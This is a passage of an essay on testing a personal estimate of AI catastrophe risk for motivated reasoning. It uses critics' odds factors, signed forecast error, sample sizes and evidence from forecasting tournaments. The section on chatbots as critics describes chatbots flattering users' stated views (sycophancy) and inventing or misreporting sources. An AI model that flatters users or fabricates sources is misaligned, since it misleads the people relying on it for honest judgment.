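The average is geometric, the square root of the product of the two factors. It suits odds because it treats dividing by two and multiplying by two as equal and opposite. If the critics lean in opposite directions by about the same amount, their biases cancel. Here the average happens to match the 27% that the evidence warranted, but a real person could not check this. Two critics might also both be wrong in the same direction.

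Once both critics have given an overall answer, the person can ask them how much each reason contributed. Suppose the critic who thinks the risk is high assigns factors of 1.2 to D, 1.2 to E and 1.08 to F, and the other critic assigns 1.6, 1.2 and 1.1. The person's own factors were 2.15, 1.5 and 1.17. The critics disagree most about D, where their general views about AI matter most. They agree about E, the poor record of past predictions of technological disaster, so their opposite leanings on AI are unlikely to explain why the person gave E more weight than either of them did.

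### What the gap to 15% means

The person gave the essays about twice as much weight as the critics did on average, and more than even the critic who already thought the risk was low. This is evidence that 15% is too low, but it doesn't explain the difference. The person may have overrated the arguments because they wanted relief, or may have trusted the authors more than the critics did. They might also know something they left out of their list of reasons, in which case they could add it and ask two new critics.

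Two answers also give little information about how widely disinterested readers would differ. A rough check is to treat the critics as random picks from a group of such readers, whose factors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The standard formula for predicting one more value from a small sample then gives an 11% chance that a third reader would answer 15% or lower. If a third critic answered 27%, the chance that a fourth would answer 15% or lower would fall to about 3%. These figures are only a guide, because critics chosen for their opposing views aren't a random sample, but they suggest that a third critic would be well worth asking.

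If both critics had answered 15%, the person could be more confident that the essays supported that estimate. But the person still wouldn't know whether they had reasoned well or had wanted relief and reached a supported estimate by luck. The critics might also have wanted relief.

The person can count their own factor equally with the two from the critics instead of adopting the critics' average. The average of all three is about 2.3, which lowers 40% to 22%. They should decide how much weight to give the critics before seeing the answers, because afterwards it would be easy to conclude that the critics had missed the point, especially for someone with a large bias blind spot. Vazire has found that small amounts of feedback do little to change how people see themselves, so someone who receives these answers may lower their opinion of the critics instead.

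### Chatbots as critics

A chatbot is cheaper and easier to ask than two experts, and many people would find it less embarrassing. But companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. Researchers call the tendency to agree with or flatter the user "sycophancy". Someone who writes "I was terrified, but these essays convinced me that the risk is only 15%" has told the chatbot which answer they would like.

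Leaving out the numbers and the fear should help, and with a chatbot the person can also check how much the wording matters. They can present the reasons in three new conversations, first as their own, then as those of someone they think is wrong, and then without mentioning whose they are. Suppose the chatbot answers that the essays divide the odds by 3.2, 1.4 and 2. The largest answer is about 2.3 times the smallest. The person is trying to detect an extra factor of 2.1, so this chatbot's answers depend too much on the wording to be useful for that.

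No human critic could repeatedly read the essays for the first time in this way. But consistent answers may still be wrong. A chatbot's developer also has a commercial interest in how dangerous people think AI is, which might affect how it trains the chatbot to discuss the subject. And because developers train different chatbots on much of the same text, agreement among several chatbots may be only slightly stronger evidence than one chatbot's answer.

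People may not realise how much a machine's answers influence them. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants worked with several algorithms, including an accurate one and a biased one. They thought the accurate one had influenced them more, but the biased one had made them more biased by about as much as the accurate one had made them more accurate. The participants weren't discussing AI risk with a chatbot, but the result is still a reason to be careful. Celiktutan and colleagues found that people readily see bias in an algorithm's decisions, but it seems they can still miss how that bias affects their own decisions.

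A chatbot may be more useful for finding objections than for judging their strength. The person could ask one to find the replies they never opened and the best published objections to D, E and F. They could then read the originals, because chatbots sometimes invent sources or misreport what an author argued.

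## Scoring one's forecasts

A critic may share the person's hopes about AI, but the outcome of a forecast doesn't depend on what anyone hoped. The person who puts the risk of catastrophe at 15% can make forecasts about AI that will be settled within months, then check whether events were more alarming than they expected. If events usually were, the person's forecasts on those questions tend to be too reassuring, and their estimate for catastrophe may be too.

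### Accuracy and direction

Forecasters often measure accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, it is

Brier score = (f − o)²

where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Someone who says 75% scores about 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and forecasters average them over many questions. Always saying 50% gives a score of 0.25.

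Signed error leaves out the square, which keeps the direction of the mistakes:

signed error = average of (f − o)

To use the signed error here, the person phrases every question so that "yes" is the alarming answer. A negative error then means they expected fewer alarming events than happened, which is a bias towards reassuring forecasts.

Suppose that alarming events happen 30% of the time and the person always says 20%. Their expected Brier score is 0.3 × 0.8² + 0.7 × 0.2², or 0.22. If they had said 30%, it would have been 0.21. Hardly anyone would notice the difference, but the signed error is −10 percentage points. The Brier score would also be 0.22 for someone who always said 40% and so leaned towards alarm. In general, the expected Brier score is

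p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

where p is how often the events really happen. No forecaster can reduce p(1 − p), which comes from chance. The lean adds only its own square, so ten points of bias add just 0.01.

But a signed error near zero doesn't show skill. If about 30% of the events happened, someone who said 30% every time would have one without knowing anything about the individual events. A forecaster could also get one by noticing that their average was too low and raising their next few forecasts. It is therefore best to keep both scores and not look at the running total until the end.

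American football fans can remain biased even as their predictions become more accurate. For *Hope Over Experience*, Massey, Simmons and Armor (2011) collected fans' predictions every week of the 2008 season and rewarded accuracy. According to Pacific Standard's *Hope Springs Eternal for NFL Fans*, the fans predicted wins for their favourite team at least 60% of the time and for other teams about 50%. They were as optimistic after four months of results as after four weeks. But their picks became more accurate during the season, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Irrational Optimism*. A fan who looked only at accuracy would have seen improvement and missed the bias.

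### How many questions it takes

Luck makes signed error unreliable over a small number of questions. If alarming events happen 30% of the time, the standard deviation of a single outcome is √(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.46. The standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck shifts the average, is then

standard error = 0.46 / √n

where n is the number of independent questions. Researchers often treat a result as meaningful if it is at least two standard errors from zero. A lean of 10 points reaches that threshold at 84 questions. Even then, luck would push the measured lean below the threshold about half the time, so a person who really leaned by 10 points would have only an even chance of finding out. An 80% chance takes about 165 questions.

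| True lean | Questions needed to reach two standard errors | For an 80% chance of detection | For an 80% chance, if the questions come in related groups of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 336 | about 660 | about 1,450 |
| 10 points | 84 | about 165 | about 363 |
| 20 points | 21 | about 41 | about 91 |

The last column is more realistic for AI, because one powerful new model can determine the answers to several questions about test scores at once. Its figures are based on an assumed correlation of 0.3 between outcomes within each group and none between groups, which multiplies the number of questions needed by 2.2.

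Adding questions may never be enough to detect a lean if every question is slightly correlated with every other, for instance because they all depend on how fast AI improves. With a correlation of only 0.05, the standard error can't fall below about 10 points, so a 10-point lean would never reach two standard errors. Spreading the questions over several years should help, since a surprise that affects one year's questions may have little effect on the next year's.

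In the running example, the wish for relief divided the odds of catastrophe by 2.1. The same factor would lower a 30% forecast to 17%, and a forecaster would need about 97 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of that size. This assumes that the wish affects forecasts on small questions as much as forecasts of catastrophe, and nobody knows whether it does.

Measuring skill also takes many questions. Telling the Future's *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, estimates that it takes around 100 to distinguish consistently accurate forecasters from lucky ones. Participants in the project, the tournament that identified the superforecasters, took nine months to build such a record.

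### Keeping score before and after a revision

The person should start with questions that will be answered within about six months. It would be better to take them from a forecasting site or ask a friend to write them, because someone who chooses their own questions can pick ones where they expect good news. The questions should bear on the person's reasons for their estimate. If they moved their estimate to 15% mainly because they expect companies to notice dangerous behaviour in weak systems, they could forecast whether an outside group will report a dangerous ability that a company's own tests missed.

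They then record a probability for each question in their dated log and decide which answer would be alarming. They have to do this before the outcome is known, because many events can be read as either reassuring or alarming. If a company delays a product after a failed safety test, someone who wants comfort can take the delay as a sign that the tests work, and someone who expects disaster can take it to mean the product was dangerous.

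Once the answers are in, the person compares their signed error before and after the revision. An invented example shows how uncertain the result can be:

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 60 | 60 |
| Average forecast of an alarming answer | 34% | 20% |
| Share with an alarming answer | 30% | 30% |
| Signed error | +4 points | −10 points |

The person went from a slight lean towards alarm to a larger one towards comfort, a change of 14 points. But the standard error of that change is about 8.4 points. Even if the lean hadn't changed, chance would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change of 10 points, the person would need about 330 questions in each period.

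To save effort, a person could forecast the same questions in March and again in April, but they would still need many outcomes to learn which forecasts were closer to the truth. The outcomes cancel when the March errors are subtracted from the April errors, so the change in average signed error is just the change in the average forecast. This removes the noise, but it shows only that the person became more optimistic, which they already knew.

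Someone who starts scoring their forecasts only after the revision can still measure their current bias, but they can't tell whether they had it before.

### From near-term questions to catastrophe

No one can usefully score the catastrophe estimate itself. If a forecast covers the years up to 2100 and no catastrophe happens, a person who said 15% will have a Brier score of 0.02 and one who said 40% will have 0.16. The lower estimate does better in every future in which people survive to work out the scores, even if 40% was more reasonable. A single outcome would also provide very little evidence about either person's judgment.

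People therefore have to hope that performance on near-term questions is evidence of performance on the distant one. The best test so far is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few participants changed their minds, although the organisers paid bonuses for persuading others.

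Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, think this is easier to understand if participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views "as the risks of embarrassing accuracy feedback receded". In support, they note that people who were very worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If they are right, near-term scores could fail to detect motivated reasoning. The person in the case might forecast the next six months carefully, knowing those forecasts will be scored, and let the wish for relief affect only the long-run estimate, which nobody will ever check.

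But people who reason fairly can also agree about the next two years and disagree about the next eighty. In the institute's later project with AI sceptics and worried experts, different short-term expectations explained little of their disagreement.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the accuracy of the tournament's participants with their views on long-term risk. It measures accuracy on the 38 of 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

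A correlation near zero on 38 questions doesn't prove that near-term skill is irrelevant. With so few questions, luck affects individual scores a lot, which makes any real relationship look weaker. The questions also covered subjects as different as bioweapons and renewable energy. The next batch of questions will have answers in 2030.

The comparison also measured accuracy rather than the direction of errors, and direction may be more relevant. On four measures of AI progress, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, while superforecasters had given them 9.7%. The experts, who were more worried about AI, were therefore less surprised by its progress, even though the two groups were about equally accurate overall. This is only weak evidence, because all four results depended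 on the same rapid improvement in language models and may amount to little more than one independent result.

Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Anyone keeping score could record each rule's prediction alongside their own forecast. If extending the trend gives a 35% chance of something alarming and the person says 20%, they should be able to explain the difference.

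### Scoring by agreement with other forecasters

Forecasters can get a score without waiting for an outcome if they predict each other's answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad et al., 2021) proposes dividing forecasters with good records into separate groups and asking each person to predict the other group's median forecast. Someone who expects the others to research the question properly should do the same, because the truth is the most obvious answer for them all to converge on.

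The researchers tested part of this idea on ten questions that would have answers within a month, such as the number of new COVID-19 cases on a given day. They told some of their 1,284 participants that the most accurate would win a bonus, others that the bonus would go to those who came closest to a panel of superforecasters, and a control group that nobody would score their forecasts. They then compared all the forecasts with what happened, on a scale where more negative numbers mean greater accuracy. The median was −0.53 for the group offered a bonus for accuracy, −0.52 for the group offered one for matching the panel and −0.34 for the control group. On another measure, which used each person's full range of forecasts, the panel group did slightly worse than the accuracy group but better than the control group.

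*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that these participants predicted a separate panel of experts, whereas in the full method two groups predict each other, so the experiment didn't test whether groups can do without the experts. Karger and colleagues also used two teams of superforecasters to rank COVID-19 policies, but nobody could check those answers against the outcome in the same way.

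Agreement can also come from a shared mistake. In an example from Karger and colleagues, three forecasters predict how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize if their answers match. They could all do careful research and say 500 million, or all do none and say zero. Proposed remedies include recruiting people known to work hard, keeping teams anonymous and asking judges to rate participants' written reasons.

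A forecaster who thinks the other forecasters are biased has a reason to copy that bias. Karger and colleagues reply that nobody should expect bias from people with strong records. This reply is less convincing for AI, since the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had excellent records and still gave a 2.3% chance to the Olympiad result that AI systems achieved in July 2025. Their records also don't show that they are free from the wish for a safe future.

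The 2022 tournament also used predictions of other people's views, and participants who predicted those views well gave lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe. This could mean that better judges see less danger, or that a high score mainly shows that someone's opinion is typical. Suppose most people in a group put the risk near 5%, a few put it at 40%, and everyone assumes that others think somewhat as they do. The people near 5% will predict the group's views better even if 40% is correct.

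The exercise could help the person at 15% in a more limited way if they predicted the estimate that a panel of calm, well-informed readers would give after reading the same essays. Wanting relief gives them less reason to distort this prediction, because they can predict 27% for the panel and still believe 15% themselves. If they do, they have to explain why they disagree with readers whose judgment they expect to be good. The panel can then read the essays and give its estimate, which tests the prediction.

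### A lean is not a motive

A large and reliable signed error shows that someone's forecasts lean in one direction, but missing information or a poor model of the world can cause this as well as a wish can. Two assessments of AI forecasts from 2026 found errors in opposite directions.

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters. In late 2025, the institute asked them how well the best AI system would do on a difficult programming test. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert appeared to be "substantially underestimating" progress.

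The test had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, but that together they had solved three different problems, so the advance for AI as a whole was smaller than it looked. Still, the experts had also underestimated AI in 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact over the previous nine months.

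The other assessment concerns *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of AI progress from 2025 to 2027 by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the scenario with what happened in 2025. They estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. For example, in the scenario, the best score on a test of software repair rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual best score by then was only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue grew slightly faster than predicted.

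The 65% depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power, so they averaged within each category before combining the categories. Counting each prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. They explained why they gave computing power less weight, and their choice made their scenario look worse. But someone grading their own forecasts in private could easily choose the more flattering average, so deciding on the method beforehand is safer.

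The scenario also wasn't a set of probability forecasts, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or a signed error from it without adding probabilities that its authors never gave. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that they wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, and that its overall timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. A detailed story will be wrong in many places even if its author has no bias.

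If fast progress is alarming, the panel's experts erred towards comfort and *AI 2027* erred towards alarm. Critics could easily supply a motive for either error. But in a reply under the grading post, the AI Futures Project says that *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025 because it was written before METR published a study showing that AI tools slowed programmers down. People with no wish for fast progress could have made the same mistake.

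Forecasters err in different directions on different questions about AI progress. According to the grading, participants in a survey at the start of 2025 expected the best score on the software test to reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two. Whether these forecasters seem to have expected too much or too little of AI therefore depends on which question is scored.

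Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that people who expected very advanced AI before 2030 tended to predict higher test scores than people who expected it later. But someone can predict the same scores and still expect it later, if they think the tests are a poor measure of how close such AI is. Two people could therefore make identical signed errors in forecasting test scores and disagree about whether those errors should change their view of the danger.

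To help isolate the effect of motive, Simmons and Massey (2012), in *Is optimism real?*, asked some football fans to predict a game involving their favourite team and others to predict a game between teams they didn't care about. The fans with a favourite were much more likely to pick that team than neutral fans were. A person can make a similar comparison by adding AI questions whose answers they have no feelings about to their own list, such as how many chips a company will sell. If they underestimate chip sales as often as dangerous behaviour, they probably expect too little change in general. If they underestimate only dangerous behaviour, wishful thinking becomes a more plausible explanation.

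They might also just know less about safety than about chips. Because this test compares two averages, it needs roughly twice as many questions of each kind.

### Whether keeping score reduces bias

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, tested different ways of holding forecasters to account. They randomly assigned 1,850 people to be judged on accuracy, on how well they reasoned, or on both. Participants had ten months to answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The researchers measured accuracy with the version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 2, which gives scores twice as large as the 0-to-1 version on yes-or-no questions.

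The averaged forecasts of people judged on accuracy alone scored 0.28 (lower is better), compared with 0.33 for people judged on reasoning alone and 0.30 for those judged on both. This is a reason to prefer scores to the feeling of having thought carefully. In a separate comparison, people accountable for accuracy again scored 0.28, while people who received no feedback scored 0.41. Chang and colleagues caution that the people without feedback were not a randomly assigned control group. They also hadn't been trained in forecasting, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because another untrained group that was accountable for accuracy scored 0.27.

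These results concern accuracy, and the football fans became more accurate without losing their optimism. Most participants probably also cared less about the answers than a frightened person cares about AI. Simmons and Massey offered fans either $5 or $50 for a correct prediction, and those with a favourite team were still optimistic when offered $50.

Accountability can also fail or do harm. The National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) calls it "no panacea" and recommends carefully controlled trials before intelligence agencies adopt more of it. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has worked on many of these tournaments, told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment. In the quite specialised forms that do, people must expect to answer to an audience they respect and whose views they don't know, and they must not feel pressure to defend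 something they have already said or done.

People who know what their audience thinks can simply agree with it, and announcing an estimate, such as 15%, gives them a position to protect. The person in the case will have both problems if they post their new estimate in a group of worried friends and promise to report their scores. It would be better to agree, before making the forecasts, to show the scores to someone knowledgeable who hasn't revealed their own estimate.

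If the lean remains after all this, the person can still correct for it. Someone whose record reliably shows a 10-point lean towards comfort can add 10 points to their next forecasts on similar questions, whether or not they know why they lean. They should write down both the original and the corrected forecast, since they may start lowering their originals once they expect a correction. They can't simply add the same 10 points to a 15% estimate of catastrophe, because their record covers only questions that were answered within months.
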